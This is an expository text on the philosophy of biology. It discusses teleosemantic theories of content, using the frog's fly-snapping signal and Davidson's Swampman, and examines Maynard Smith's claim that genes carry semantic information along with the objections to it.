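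### Fly, food or dark speck?

Neander's own theory, which she developed in 2013 and 2017, starts with the system that produces the signal. She argued that sensory systems have the function of responding to certain causes by going into certain states, and that each state represents the cause that is supposed to trigger it. Evolution can only have selected a visual system for sensitivities that the system had. Frogs' eyes have been sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but never to nutritional value. On Neander's view, the signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present. She argued that it represents the object rather than the light the object reflects because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object.

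A third proposal comes from Martínez, who suggested in 2013 that the signal refers to the natural kind that explains why smallness, darkness, movement and food value so often occur together. That would be something like "fly". The three proposals disagree about when the signal is true:

| Proposed content | A live fly triggers it | An edible beetle triggers it | A moving scrap of cardboard triggers it |
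|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food (Millikan) | True | True | False |
| Fly (Martínez) | True | False | False |
| Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | True | True | True |

Millikan's choice explains why frogs have the snapping mechanism and why some snaps succeed and others fail. It does not explain why a frog snaps at cardboard but ignores a motionless fly, which Neander's choice does. Neander's choice also fits the way scientists usually describe vision, as a process that picks out visible features before deeper properties such as edibility. Choosing "fly" explains why a rule as crude as snapping at specks has worked so well.

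On Neander's theory, the frog's eye represents a cardboard dummy correctly, because the dummy really is small, dark and moving. The theory still allows for errors, since frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, and their signals are then false. On Millikan's theory, even a healthy eye can produce a false signal.

Fodor used the frog to argue that natural selection could never determine whether a state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Suppose that in some pond all flies are small, dark, moving things, and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Frogs there gained the same benefit under either description of what they snapped at, so a biologist can describe the function either way. Content that depends on a biologist's choice of words is not a natural fact about the frog. Millikan and Neander can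 each give a definite answer even for this pond, but their answers differ. Seeing the speck, catching it and digesting it all helped frogs survive, and each theory ties content to a different one of these stages.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski made the disagreement clearer with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf. Yet a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and Pietroski says it would happily join a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts that her theory gives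 the state this meaning anyway. On Neander's theory, the state means red. That seems to describe what a kimu sees better, but the meaning Millikan assigns explains why kimu still climb hills.

Some philosophers, including Bergman (2021), think that there is no single right answer about the frog. Bergman compared this indeterminacy to the ordinary vagueness of words. This seems reasonable for the simplified frog, because its signal leads to only one response, and the frog behaves the same way whether the signal means "food" or "speck". If an animal also used the signal for something unconnected with eating, such as keeping track of moving objects when full, we would have better grounds for choosing one meaning. A signal with somewhat indefinite content can still be false if some situations fit none of the possible meanings. For example, the frog's signal would be false if its own leg set it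 off, since the leg is neither food nor a small dark speck.

### A duplicate without a history

If content depends on past selection, one of two physically identical creatures can have it while the other has none. The standard test case comes from Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks into town and chats with Davidson's friends, who notice nothing odd. But on the usual account of function, Swampman's organs have no functions and his brain states have no content, because he has no ancestors. This implies that when he says it is sunny, he expresses no belief that could be true or false, which many people find incredible.

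Neander replied that people attribute functions to Swampman's eyes, and contents to his brain, out of habit, because in the real world anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection. This reply is more convincing for eyes than for experiences. If Swampman has a sensation of red, then presumably something seems red to him, and that is already a state with content. Defenders of teleosemantics have to deny either that he has the sensation or that the sensation has content.

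Millikan and Neander also argued that intuitions are a poor guide here. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, but this showed nothing about water. Millikan held that scientific categories group things that are alike for a good reason. Humans resemble one another because of their shared history, whereas Swampman resembles them by accident, so he is not a member of the species. If representation is also a historical category, he has no representations. David Papineau made the weaker claim that teleosemantics describes what content is only in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Critics answer that a theory of what content consists in must hold in imaginary cases too.

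Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory of representation allows the relevant history to be much shorter. It applies to systems that produce some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also responds to changes in light barely does. The outcome must also have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning, or by having helped the individual to survive. Finally, the system must achieve the outcome through internal states that stand in useful relations to the world. These relations may be correlations or a match in structure, like that between a map and a town. Shea does not require a separate consumer, which makes the theory easier to apply to brains in which everything connects with everything else.

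As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content when he first appears. Swampman acquires content as he deals with his surroundings and feedback stabilises some of his behaviour. If he reaches for a door handle, misses and adjusts, his internal states soon help explain a pattern of success. Critics think Shea's requirements are too weak, as the flowers might suggest. Shea's theory may also have the same problem with infected flies and crows as Millikan's.

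*What really lives in the swamp?* argues against requiring either the long or the short history. It agrees with Millikan that nobody should simply assume that Swampman has representations, and examines what scientific explanations rely on. Suppose that one laboratory studies Davidson and another studies Swampman, and neither knows which man it has. Each explains its subject's memory and navigation in terms of internal representations. The two sets of models would predict behaviour equally well and be equally useful to a doctor. The history therefore seems to add nothing to the explanations, much as a brain area seems to contribute nothing to a task if an animal performs the task just as well without it. Shea could reply that Swampman has acquired a short history by the time he reaches the laboratory, but the experimenter could then bring him in sooner.

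This is a good argument about predicting what Swampman will do, but it is less convincing about error. The second laboratory would count some of his answers as mistakes, but only by standards it learned from ordinary humans. Suppose the lightning had instead produced a creature that flicks its tongue at dark specks and is unlike any known species. Researchers could trace every nerve impulse and still have no grounds for calling a flick a mistake until they knew what flicking does for the creature.

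Past selection may not be the only thing that can give a trait a function. Bence Nanay has proposed that a trait's function is whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, whether or not it ever has, though his account has been heavily criticized. The philosopher Rosa Cao also wants a notion of function that does not depend on history, because neuroscientists talk about representations without mentioning evolution. Swampman is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that content requires a history of selection than for the claim that content requires a function.

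### Does the explanation start too late?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a different objection, about how representation began. Wu agrees that natural selection involves no content, and does not dispute what teleosemantics says about animals that already have representations. But Wu sees a problem in the notion of use, because a state counts as a representation only if it belongs to a system that already uses such states to guide behaviour. The origin of that kind of organisation is what needs explaining, and explaining it by an earlier system of the same kind only postpones the question. Wu compares this to explaining the first replicator by genetic replication. According to Wu, Dretske's learning period has the same fault, because a creature must have the right internal organisation before it can learn to use an indicator.

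We can assess the objection by trying to tell the story without presupposing content. Suppose a remote ancestor of the frog has a light-sensitive cell that connects to nothing. In one of its offspring, a mutation links the cell to a muscle, so that a passing shadow makes the animal lunge. At this stage "use" means only that the cell's firing causes the lunge, and the firing has no function. But the lunge sometimes catches food, so the offspring leaves more descendants, and they inherit the link. Many generations later, the link exists because the firing coincided with food often enough. By Millikan's standards the firing now has content, although the story involves only causes and reproduction.

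Wu anticipates this kind of answer and replies that describing physical states does not explain why they count as representations. A defender of teleosemantics will say that being a representation consists in having this sort of history and use, as being water consists in being H₂O. Whether that is satisfying depends on whether the history and use do what content is supposed to do. In the frog they do much of this, because they allow the signal to be false and explain why the signal is about the food rather than the food being about the signal.

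Wu's objection has more force against the bigger claim that the frog has representations in Wu's sense. Such representations must be able to go wrong by the system's own standards, and not just by an observer's. A frog that keeps leaping at dummies shows little sign of meeting that condition. The story of the lunging ancestor explains how a signal could come to be false, but not how any animal came to notice its own mistake. Tyler Burge, a philosopher of perception, makes the related complaint that teleosemantics counts too many simple systems as having representations.

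This account also leaves the beginning of content vague. The signal that triggered the first lunge had no content, and the signal that triggered a lunge many generations later did, but no particular generation was the first whose signals meant food. Biologists accept the same vagueness about the first member of a species.

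## Maynard Smith's argument that genes carry meaningful information

Biologists describe genes in terms used for messages, such as "code," "transcription," "translation" and "proofreading." In *The Concept of Information in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith (2000) argued that genes literally carry semantic information, and that they do so because of natural selection. Natural selection also gives the frog's signals their content, according to most teleosemantic theories.

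A gene is a stretch of DNA, a long molecule built from four kinds of unit, the bases A, C, G and T. To make a protein, a cell copies the gene into a similar molecule called messenger RNA. A structure called a ribosome then moves along the copy and adds one amino acid to a growing chain for every three bases, a group called a codon. The chain folds into a protein, which may digest a sugar, help a muscle contract or switch other genes on and off. The genetic code is the list of which codon adds which amino acid.

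### Natural selection as the coder

Maynard Smith began with a passage from a 1997 book by Martin Mahner and Mario Bunge, who held that information theory does not apply to DNA. The theory presupposes a coder, a transmitter, a channel, a receiver and a decoder, and they could find none of these in a chemical system. They added that describing a chemical process with words like "translation" does not turn it into a signal that carries a message. They also thought that copying between molecules produces so few errors that probability, and therefore Shannon's theory, does not apply.

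He found the last two points easy to answer. Sound waves and electric currents can carry messages, so there is no reason why molecules can't. Engineers have avoided chemical carriers only because it is hard to get information into and out of them, a problem that living things have solved. A lack of errors doesn't rule out information either, because books carry information even though typesetting is virtually free of errors.

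In Shannon's theory, probability applies to the choice of message as well as to noise. If the four bases are equally likely, specifying each one takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Real bases are not quite equally likely, and neighbouring bases are correlated, but Maynard Smith thought the correction small enough to ignore. He noted that the redundancy of the genetic code makes a larger difference. A three-base codon could carry 6 bits, but the 64 codons specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so each conveys at most about 4.4 bits about the protein.

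Maynard Smith was more worried about the lack of a coder. In telegraphy, one person codes a message and another decodes it. Ribosomes do something like decoding when they build a protein from RNA, but no part of the cell coded the protein into RNA. He answered that natural selection is the coder. Out of many possible sequences, it left those that specify proteins with a "meaning", by which he meant that the proteins function in a way that helps the organism survive.

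The analogy between natural selection and a telegraph operator is loose. An operator starts from a message and looks up the dots and dashes, whereas selection starts from sequences that mutation has produced and removes the organisms whose proteins work badly. Selection is more like the customer who chooses the message. But a loose analogy is enough for Maynard Smith's purpose, which was to explain how a sequence can be as it is because of what it does, without anybody having intended it.

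Shannon's measure cannot explain the meaning of a gene. Randomly shuffling a gene's bases would leave about 2 bits per base, but the result would almost certainly not specify a working protein. Maynard Smith therefore thought that the main difficulty in applying information theory to genetics was the meaning of the message, not its transmission. He added that human communication has the same difficulty, as Weaver had recognised.

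The comparison between heredity and communication is older than molecular biology. August Weismann, writing around 1900, denied that children inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life, such as a blacksmith's large arm muscles. He wrote that this would be like an English telegram arriving in China in Chinese. Maynard Smith admired the insight but not the reasoning, since telephones transmit in both directions. He thought a CD player was a better comparison, because it turns the pattern on a disc into music but can't turn singing into a new disc. According to the central dogma of molecular biology, DNA and RNA sequences determine protein sequences, but proteins never determine the sequences of DNA or RNA. This gives genetic information a direction that mutual information lacks. But the direction is only that of cause and effect, so it doesn't distinguish genes from food and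 sunlight, which also affect a growing body.

### Signals that could have meant something else

Maynard Smith called genes symbols. He took the word from semiotics, the study of signs, where a symbol has no necessary connection with what it means. The genetic code fits this description. The codon CAC codes for the amino acid histidine, but he saw no chemical reason why it should not code for glycine instead. The pairing depends on adaptor molecules, which bind a codon at one end and carry an amino acid at the other, and on the enzymes that attach the amino acids to them. Mutations sometimes alter these pairings, which can be lethal.

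Maynard Smith found the same arbitrariness in the way cells switch genes on and off. The biochemist Jacques Monod had called it *gratuité* ("gratuity" in translation). Monod worked on bacteria that make the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. In his 1965 Nobel lecture, he recalled comparing a strain that could not use lactose with a mutant that could. Only the mutant could produce the enzyme system in response to the sugar.

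He and François Jacob then worked out the mechanism. A regulatory gene specifies a protein called a repressor, which attaches to the DNA and keeps the lactose genes switched off. When lactose enters the cell, it attaches to a different part of the repressor. This changes the repressor's shape so that it detaches from the DNA, and the cell starts to make the enzymes.

Gratuity arises because the repressor binds lactose and DNA at separate sites. Lactose never touches the DNA, so nothing in its chemistry requires it to switch on the genes for digesting lactose. A different repressor could connect another sugar to the same genes, or lactose to other genes. Monod's laboratory also found no correlation between how readily the lactose-digesting enzyme broke down a compound and how strongly that compound triggered the enzyme's production. Maynard Smith was confident that bacteria would have evolved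 to switch these genes on in response to maltose if that had served them better.

As with the rewired fire alarm, every step in the bacteria obeys the laws of nature, but those laws don't determine which signal triggers which response. The owner's wishes determined this for the alarm, and natural selection did for the bacteria.

Maynard Smith did not, however, think that information requires arbitrariness. He considered a world, imagined by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which proteins act as templates for new proteins. There are 20 kinds of connector molecule, and each connector binds to an amino acid in the old chain and to another of the same kind in the new one. This world would have no code, because nothing in it stands for a different kind of thing, but he thought the notion of information would be just as relevant there.

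### A mouse gene in a fly's leg

Sahotra Sarkar, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1996 that attempts to extend Monod's model from bacteria to organisms whose cells have nuclei had failed. Maynard Smith doubted that any developmental geneticist would agree, and described an experiment on flies.

Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995), in *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene*, studied *eyeless*, a fruit-fly gene named after the reduced or missing eyes of flies with a faulty copy. The gene specifies a regulatory protein and is normally active in the larva's nervous system and the parts that become the eyes. The team crossed two kinds of fly. One made a yeast protein in the tissues that become legs, wings and antennae, and the other carried an extra copy of *eyeless* that this protein would switch on. The offspring therefore had an active *eyeless* gene in those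 tissues, and at 25°C all of them grew extra eyes. One eye on a wing had about 350 facets, compared with about 800 in a normal eye. The extra eyes contained light-sensitive cells, though the team did not know whether these had made the right connections to the brain.

Next they tried the corresponding mouse gene, known as *Small eye* or *Pax-6*, which Maynard Smith also called *eyeless*. Eye tissue grew on the flies' legs again, and it had the facets of a fly's compound eye. Mice and flies have evolved separately for more than 500 million years, yet at least 90% of the amino acids match in the two most similar stretches of the proteins.

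Maynard Smith took the gene to be sending the signal "make an eye here", or more exactly to be switching on other genes that build eyes. The experiment shows how much depends on the receiver. Halder and colleagues estimated that building a fly's eye involves more than 2,500 genes, and these genes, not the mouse gene, determined what kind of eye grew. *Pax6 in Collembola* reports a similar test with versions of the gene from two species of springtail, small relatives of insects. One species has no eyes, but its gene still produced eyes on the legs and wings of flies, though smaller ones than the gene from the species with eyes.

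This signal has lasted for 500 million years, which is puzzling if such signals are arbitrary, because the words for things change within centuries. Maynard Smith suggested that it has lasted because of the gene's position in a hierarchy of regulatory genes, in which gene A controls B, C and D, and each of those controls others. Adaptive change usually comes in small steps, but altering the gene at the top would change everything below it at once. A cell's descendants can more easily acquire a spare copy of a regulatory gene lower in the hierarchy and put it to a new use.

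The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not show that the signal is arbitrary. The gene would also have lasted if its link to eyes were chemically necessary. Better evidence comes from duplicated genes that have taken on new functions, and from mechanisms like Monod's repressor, where the attachment sites are visibly separate.

### Measuring what selection has added

Around 1960, Maynard Smith hoped to measure evolution in bits at three levels: the genes, the selection that shaped them and the finished body. The genes were easy to measure, at 2 bits per base. For selection, he counted 1 bit each time it halved a population. Suppose the base at some site is random, so a quarter of the population has the right one. Removing the other three quarters takes two halvings, or 2 bits, which is also the number of bits needed to specify a base. He admitted that evolution usually modifies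 a spare copy of a working gene rather than starting from a random sequence.

He did find one use for these figures. Every so often somebody, frequently a mathematician, announces that there has not been enough time for natural selection to produce the complexity of life, without saying how much more time it would have needed. Maynard Smith estimated that there had been time for selection to program the genome ten times over. He allowed 5,000 million years and an average of 20 generations a year, since for most of that time our ancestors were microbes. That makes

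$$5 \times 10^9 \times 20 = 10^{11} \text{ generations}.$$

The human genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ bases, so it can hold at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits. At one halving, or one bit, per generation, selection could supply $10^{11}$ bits, enough to fill the genome about 17 times. Filling it ten times would take only 0.6 bits per generation. The time assumed is slightly longer than the age of the Earth, but that makes little difference.

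The rate of selection matters more. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), which restates a 1995 result, argues that a species averaging $N$ offspring per pair can gain at most about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits of useful design information per generation in the long run, so four offspring per pair would allow 1 bit. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, arrived at about 0.29 bits per generation for evolution at a standard pace, which would still fill the genome nearly five times in $10^{11}$ generations.

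A more serious problem is that microbes could not have stored the information. A bacterium with 5 million bases can hold only 10 million bits, however many generations came before it, so early generations could not build up a stock of information for later animals. Kimura estimated that animals had accumulated about $10^8$ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when many animal groups first appear in the fossil record. This is about one sixtieth of what the human genome could hold.

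However, much of the genome may not need programming. In *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) estimate that selection clearly protects at least 7% of human DNA from change. At 2 bits per base, 7% is about $4 \times 10^8$ bits, only four times Kimura's figure.

The older speed limits are also too strict. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proved a more general limit, which is proportional to both the size of the population and the variation in fitness within it. When selection is very strong, one halving's worth of it adds about 1 bit, as Maynard Smith assumed, but when selection is weak, the same amount can add as many bits as there are individuals in the population. Real populations may fall well short of this, and some selection goes into repairing the damage done by mutation,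 which Maynard Smith's estimate left out. He was probably right that there has been plenty of time, but we can learn little from his factor of ten.

Maynard Smith could not work out how to measure information at the third level, which concerns how much information it takes to specify a body. He reasoned that the answer should cover only the features that genetically identical twins share. For a flat animal, one could make a black-and-white picture of each of two twins out of tiny dots. The pictures would differ in detail, so one would enlarge the dots until the two pictures were the same, then count the dots, allowing 1 bit for each.

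The method gives absurd results for simple shapes. A picture of random dots really does need 1 bit per dot. The *Mona Lisa* needs fewer, because neighbouring dots tend to be alike. But a black circle needs only a rule, which makes a dot black if

$$(x-a)^2 + (y-b)^2 < r^2$$

and white otherwise. In a picture a thousand dots wide and a thousand high, the dot count gives a million bits. The circle's centre and radius take about 10 bits each, or 30 in total. Genes know no geometry, but simple physical processes produce circles, and a gene can influence such a process by specifying an enzyme that sets the speed of a reaction. Maynard Smith concluded that the genome is "a recipe, not a blueprint". Counting the features of a cake does not measure the length of its recipe.

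### Ranking an organism against its alternatives

Peck and Waxman offer a different measure, which they call reproductive information. It requires a list of all the types of organism under consideration, ranked by how well each would reproduce in a given environment. Now give every type a binary label, using the shortest labels available. One way of doing this assigns labels at random, while another gives the shortest labels to the fittest types. An organism's reproductive information is the average number of digits saved by labelling it in the second way. If there are $\Omega$ types, and $Q$ of them are at least as fit as the organism (counting its own type), the result always lies within 4 bits of

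$$\log_2 \frac{\Omega}{Q}.$$

If there are a million types, and a thousand of them are at least as fit as some cactus, the formula gives about 10 bits, because halving the list about 10 times, keeping the fitter half each time, leaves only those thousand. The measure counts halvings, as Maynard Smith did, but of a list of possible organisms rather than an actual population.

The simplest way to estimate the information that selection has produced is to count the bases it protects and allow 2 bits for each. This can greatly overestimate the information when bases affect one another. Peck and Waxman show this with a standard model in which changing any base alters the effect of every other base. A population starts with a random genome of 5 million bases and keeps each beneficial mutation until no single change would help, which takes only about 17 mutations on average. Selection now protects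 every base, since any change would do harm, so counting gives 10 million bits. But selection has altered only about one base in 300,000, and the rest of the sequence is as random as it was at the start. On Peck and Waxman's formula, a genome that is only better than its 15 million nearest neighbours, those that differ from it by one base, would score around 24 bits. When bases do not interact, both methods give the best possible genome the full 2 bits per base.

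Reproductive information also differs from Shannon's measure in that it takes account of whether a match is good or bad for the organism. The rewired alarm illustrated a similar difference. If every environment contained the organisms least suited to it, with polar bears in deserts and camels on ice, the mutual information between organisms and environments could be as high as it is now, but the average reproductive information would be close to zero.

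The measure does not account for history, though, so Swampman would score as high as Davidson. Peck and Waxman reply that chance could not plausibly produce the large amounts of reproductive information found in real organisms. The measure is also nearly symmetric, because the reproductive information an organism provides about its environment is within 8 bits of what the environment provides about the organism. It measures how much selection has achieved, but does not specify what a gene is about.

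This method would be hard to use on real organisms, because varying just 10 bases gives more than a million genomes, and someone would have to determine the fitness of each. Peck and Waxman suggest ranking bodies instead, for instance by measuring how the length of an eyeball affects an animal's sight and so its hunting. Like the failed dot-counting method, this applies to bodies rather than genomes, but it measures how few alternative bodies would do as well, not how many dots it takes to draw one. They acknowledge that the answer can depend on the scale of measurement, such as whether one uses an animal's height or its square root, and they refer to other work of theirs for a solution.

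### The cloud and the weather forecast

None of these numbers explains why biologists say that genes carry information and the environment does not. On Dretske's definition, a gene carries information about the body. Somebody with the gene for achondroplasia, for example, will have short arms and legs. But a malnourished baby will be underweight, so its diet carries information about its growth in the same sense, and correlation does not distinguish the gene from the diet.

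Maynard Smith thought biologists had good reasons to distinguish genes from environmental causes such as diet. Children are likely to inherit differences that come from genes, but not those that come from diet. Evolution changes genes, and an animal's adaptations to its surroundings are likely to depend on them. He conceded that one could draw this distinction without the word "information". But biologists did use the word, and only for genes, so he looked for a sense of it that would justify this usage.

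Maynard Smith compared a black cloud with a weather forecast. Both provide information about whether it will rain, but only the forecast has the form it does because it conveys that information. He therefore said that only the forecast has intentionality. He proposed that in biology, $A$ carries information about $B$ only if $A$ has the form it does because it carries that information. A gene meets this condition because it has its sequence as a result of specifying a particular protein.

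The proposal seems circular, since it explains carrying information by carrying information. We can avoid this by describing the gene's history the way we described that of the frog's lunging ancestor. Today's sequence exists because earlier copies of it caused cells to make the same protein, which helped organisms survive and reproduce. This history doesn't assume that the sequence already carried information.

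In the article's conclusion, Maynard Smith mistakenly writes "former" where his argument requires "latter". He describes the cloud first and the forecast second, and then writes that the biological notion of information "is of the former kind; it implies intentionality", but of the two, only the forecast's information has intentionality.

Maynard Smith used a board game to show that selection can produce the same result as a designer. In Fox and Geese, four geese try to corner a fox on a draughts board. An engineer who wants a program to play the geese first invents some rules, such as staying in line and leaving no gaps. A string of 0s and 1s specifies the details of each rule and how much weight to give it. The engineer could work out a good string directly, or a computer could generate random strings, test each against a competent fox, and copy the most successful with occasional random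 changes. After enough rounds, this produces a program that always wins. Maynard Smith had tried something similar in the 1940s, without a computer.

If an engineer had written the string, nobody would object to saying that it contained instructions. But someone who saw only the string and the moves it produced could not tell whether it came from an engineer or from selection. Maynard Smith concluded that the selected string contains information too, and that DNA does for the same reason. For DNA, survival takes the place of winning the game, and the cell's machinery takes the place of the computer.

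This comparison makes it harder to claim that only a mind can produce instructions. But the evolved string cannot get its content from being indistinguishable from the engineer's. Tossing coins could, with extraordinary luck, produce an identical string, and by Maynard Smith's own definition that string would carry no information, because its form would not result from what it does. It would be like Swampman, Davidson's chance duplicate of a person, which lacks the original's history. The argument therefore has to rest on the evolved string's history, and the resemblance to design only makes that history seem a reasonable substitute for an engineer.

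Maynard Smith pointed out another weakness himself. The engineer chose the rules of play, and the method works only if those rules are good. In a living thing, some of the rules come from the laws of physics, such as how a chain of amino acids folds. Others come from facts about cells, such as that they divide, signal to their neighbours and pass on which of their genes are switched on. Biologists had identified many of the regulatory genes, but they were still working out the rules.

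### Why an enzyme carries no information

Maynard Smith added the condition that a receiver must have evolved to respond to the message. Without this condition, enzymes and hearts would also carry information, since they too have their form because of what they do. An enzyme acts on its target directly, in a way that depends on the laws of chemistry and the presence of the right substance, and nothing has evolved to receive a message from it. The protein that *eyeless* specifies, by contrast, starts the growth of an eye only because the genes involved have evolved sequences to which it attaches. Similarly, a gene has its effect only through ribosomes and the rest of the cell's machinery for making proteins.

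| | Selection gave it its form because of its effect | Its effect depends on an evolved receiver | Carries information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulatory protein | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enzyme | Yes | No | No |
| Sunlight that tans skin | No | Yes | No |
| Black cloud before rain | No | No | No |

Human skin evolved to darken in response to sunlight. Maynard Smith argued that people inherit the darkening mechanism, which selection shaped to cope with a changing environment, rather than the dark pigment itself. He classed changes in the environment as noise. Sunlight fits his definition of noise because its effect on skin does not explain why it has the form it does, though the word is odd for something that skin cells respond to so usefully.

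The same reasoning creates a difficulty for one of his examples. He called the substances that switch genes on symbolic, and lactose was his main case. Bacteria have evolved a receiver for lactose, but lactose did not get its structure by signalling to bacteria. It belongs in the table with sunlight, as something that can be symbolic in his sense without carrying information. The repressor, which evolved to regulate genes, is symbolic and also carries information.

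According to Maynard Smith, having an evolved signal and an evolved receiver also makes error possible. He quoted the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths, who had written in 1999 that semantic information is the kind for which talk of misrepresentation makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024) gives the example of an acorn, whose genes correlate better with rotting than with growing because so few acorns become oaks. On Maynard Smith's account, the genes are still instructions for growing, because selection kept them for that effect. Since instructions are neither true nor false, the error in a rotting acorn is that nothing carries them out.

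Maynard Smith's account is less clear about which instruction a gene contains. He writes in different places that DNA codes for the amino acids in a protein, that *eyeless* signals where to make an eye, and that the genome is meaningful because it generates an organism able to survive. The ancestors of mice and flies kept *eyeless* because it specified a certain protein, because that protein switched on certain other genes, and presumably because light-sensitive organs in the right place helped them survive. Selection favoured all of these effects together, just as it favoured the frog's seeing the speck, catching it and digesting it. Maynard Smith's work on animal communication leaves a similar gap. *John Maynard Smith's notion of animal signals* (2005) points out that he required both the signal and the response to have evolved, but did not say what determines a signal's content.

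## Objections to Maynard Smith and later accounts of genetic information

*Philosophy of Science* published Maynard Smith's article in 2000 with commentaries by the philosophers Kim Sterelny, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Sahotra Sarkar, and his reply to them. John Winnie's commentary, *Information and Structure in Molecular Biology*, came out in the next issue, too late for Maynard Smith to address it in his reply.

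Sarkar's objection was the most general. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, he thought Maynard Smith had written a natural history of how biologists talk about information. Everyone agreed that biologists constantly talk this way, but they disagreed about whether such talk still explains anything.

Maynard Smith claimed that genes carry semantic information and that this distinguishes them from other causes of an organism's features, such as its diet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that either claim could be true without the other, and some objections apply to only one of them.

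### The television test card

The most discussed objection is to the claim that genes are special. Griffiths (2001), in *Genetic Information*, defends what he calls the parity thesis, that any defensible definition of information in developmental biology applies to other causes of development as well as to genes.

Maynard Smith had accepted that, for Shannon information, which part of a system is the source and which is the channel depends on what the observer wants to find out. His example was an underweight baby. Griffiths uses the test card, a still picture that television stations used to broadcast. Viewers normally want to see the programme, and they treat the aerial and the set as background. An engineer wants to learn about the equipment, so the station keeps the picture constant, and any change on the screen must come from somewhere else. A crocodile's sex depends on the temperature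 of its nest, with males developing at intermediate temperatures and females at the extremes. A biologist who kept the genes constant could therefore learn about the nest's temperature from the sex of the hatchlings.

Maynard Smith hoped that requiring a history of selection would restore the difference. But selection has also shaped some of what organisms inherit besides DNA. For example, cells attach small chemical groups to stretches of DNA, which blocks the genes there, and copy this methylation pattern when they divide. Parents often add such patterns to the DNA in their eggs or sperm, apparently to influence how their offspring develop. Some insects lay their eggs on the kind of plant whose leaves they tasted as larvae, so their young acquire the same preference. Sterelny (2000), in *The “Genetic Program” Program*, gives the similar example of a butterfly that lays her eggs on the kind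 of plant she hatched on, which makes her offspring more like her.

These cases seem to meet Maynard Smith's conditions. The taste of a leaf leaves a trace in the larva because such traces led earlier insects to suitable plants, and the mechanism that responds to the trace also evolved. The taste itself did not evolve as a signal to insects, just as lactose did not evolve as a signal to bacteria.

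In a 1995 book, Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry had suggested another way to set genes apart. Methylation can only switch existing genes on or off, whereas DNA bases, like words, can form unlimited combinations. Griffiths agrees that this matters for evolution, but he objects to how Maynard Smith and Szathmáry count outcomes. They credit DNA with every outcome it could produce in combination with any state of the other inherited factors, but credit those factors only with the outcomes possible with a single genome. He adds that the effects of DNA would not be unlimited if cells responded to most sequences in the same way. His criticism of the counting is fair, but DNA would probably still produce far more outcomes than methylation if we varied one factor at a time and held the others fixed.

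Another reply identifies what is special about genes without mentioning content. Polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, is as necessary for making a protein as the gene is. But changing the amount of polymerase alters only how fast the cell makes its products, while changing the gene's sequence alters the products themselves. Ulrich Stegmann uses this contrast to illustrate the idea that genes exert unusually fine control over development. In later work with Karola Stotz, Griffiths rejected strong versions of the parity thesis and accepted that DNA and RNA have a distinctive role as templates. They also argued that other factors share some of this control, because those factors help determine the sequence of a gene's product. For example, cells with nuclei often edit the RNA copy of a gene before making a protein from it.

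Parity is a serious problem for the claim that only genes carry meaning, but it is not a reason to reject a definition of meaning based on selection. If that definition is right, some methylation patterns also have content, and biologists have used the word "information" too sparingly.

### Legs do not represent walking

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Information in Biology*, describes a problem for the claim that genes have content. Legs were selected for walking but do not represent it, so a history of selection for an effect is not enough to give something content. Maynard Smith's defenders have to explain what else gives genes content.

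Sterelny had proposed an answer in 1996 with Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison. They held that genes represent outcomes because selection favoured them for their role in development, and that anything else with such a history represents outcomes too. This excludes legs, but it also excludes prolactin, a hormone that prepares the breasts to produce milk during pregnancy, because its function is not specifically developmental. Yet prolactin is more like an ordinary message than most genes are, because a gland releases it and it travels through the blood to a distant organ that has evolved to respond.

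Maynard Smith's requirement of an evolved receiver handles prolactin better, but it has trouble with enzymes. Many enzymes act on other proteins in the same organism, and selection has also shaped those proteins, including the sites where the enzymes cut them. If such a protein counts as an evolved receiver, the enzyme that acts on it carries information after all. Maynard Smith needed another way to distinguish a signal from an ordinary chemical cause, and the obvious candidate was arbitrariness.

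### An arbitrary code that is nearly the best

Maynard Smith had contrasted the arbitrary genetic code with enzymes, whose effects follow from chemistry. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *Information, Arbitrariness, and Selection*, agreed that philosophers should examine the spread of informational language in biology. But he thought this contrast was unfair because it compared the distant effects of genes with the immediate effects of other causes. A codon's immediate effect is to bind an adaptor molecule, which is ordinary chemistry. Its pairing with an amino acid looks arbitrary only because several such steps separate the two. Any causal chain with three or four links would look just as arbitrary, since changing a middle link could change the result.

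Griffiths reports that Maynard Smith appealed to selection again in his reply, saying that a cause is symbolic if it acts through a receptor that selection has fitted to give the signal one of many possible interpretations. This criterion excludes causal chains that are merely long. But it does not single out genes, because the mechanism by which an insect uses the taste of a leaf to decide where to lay its eggs is also an evolved receptor.

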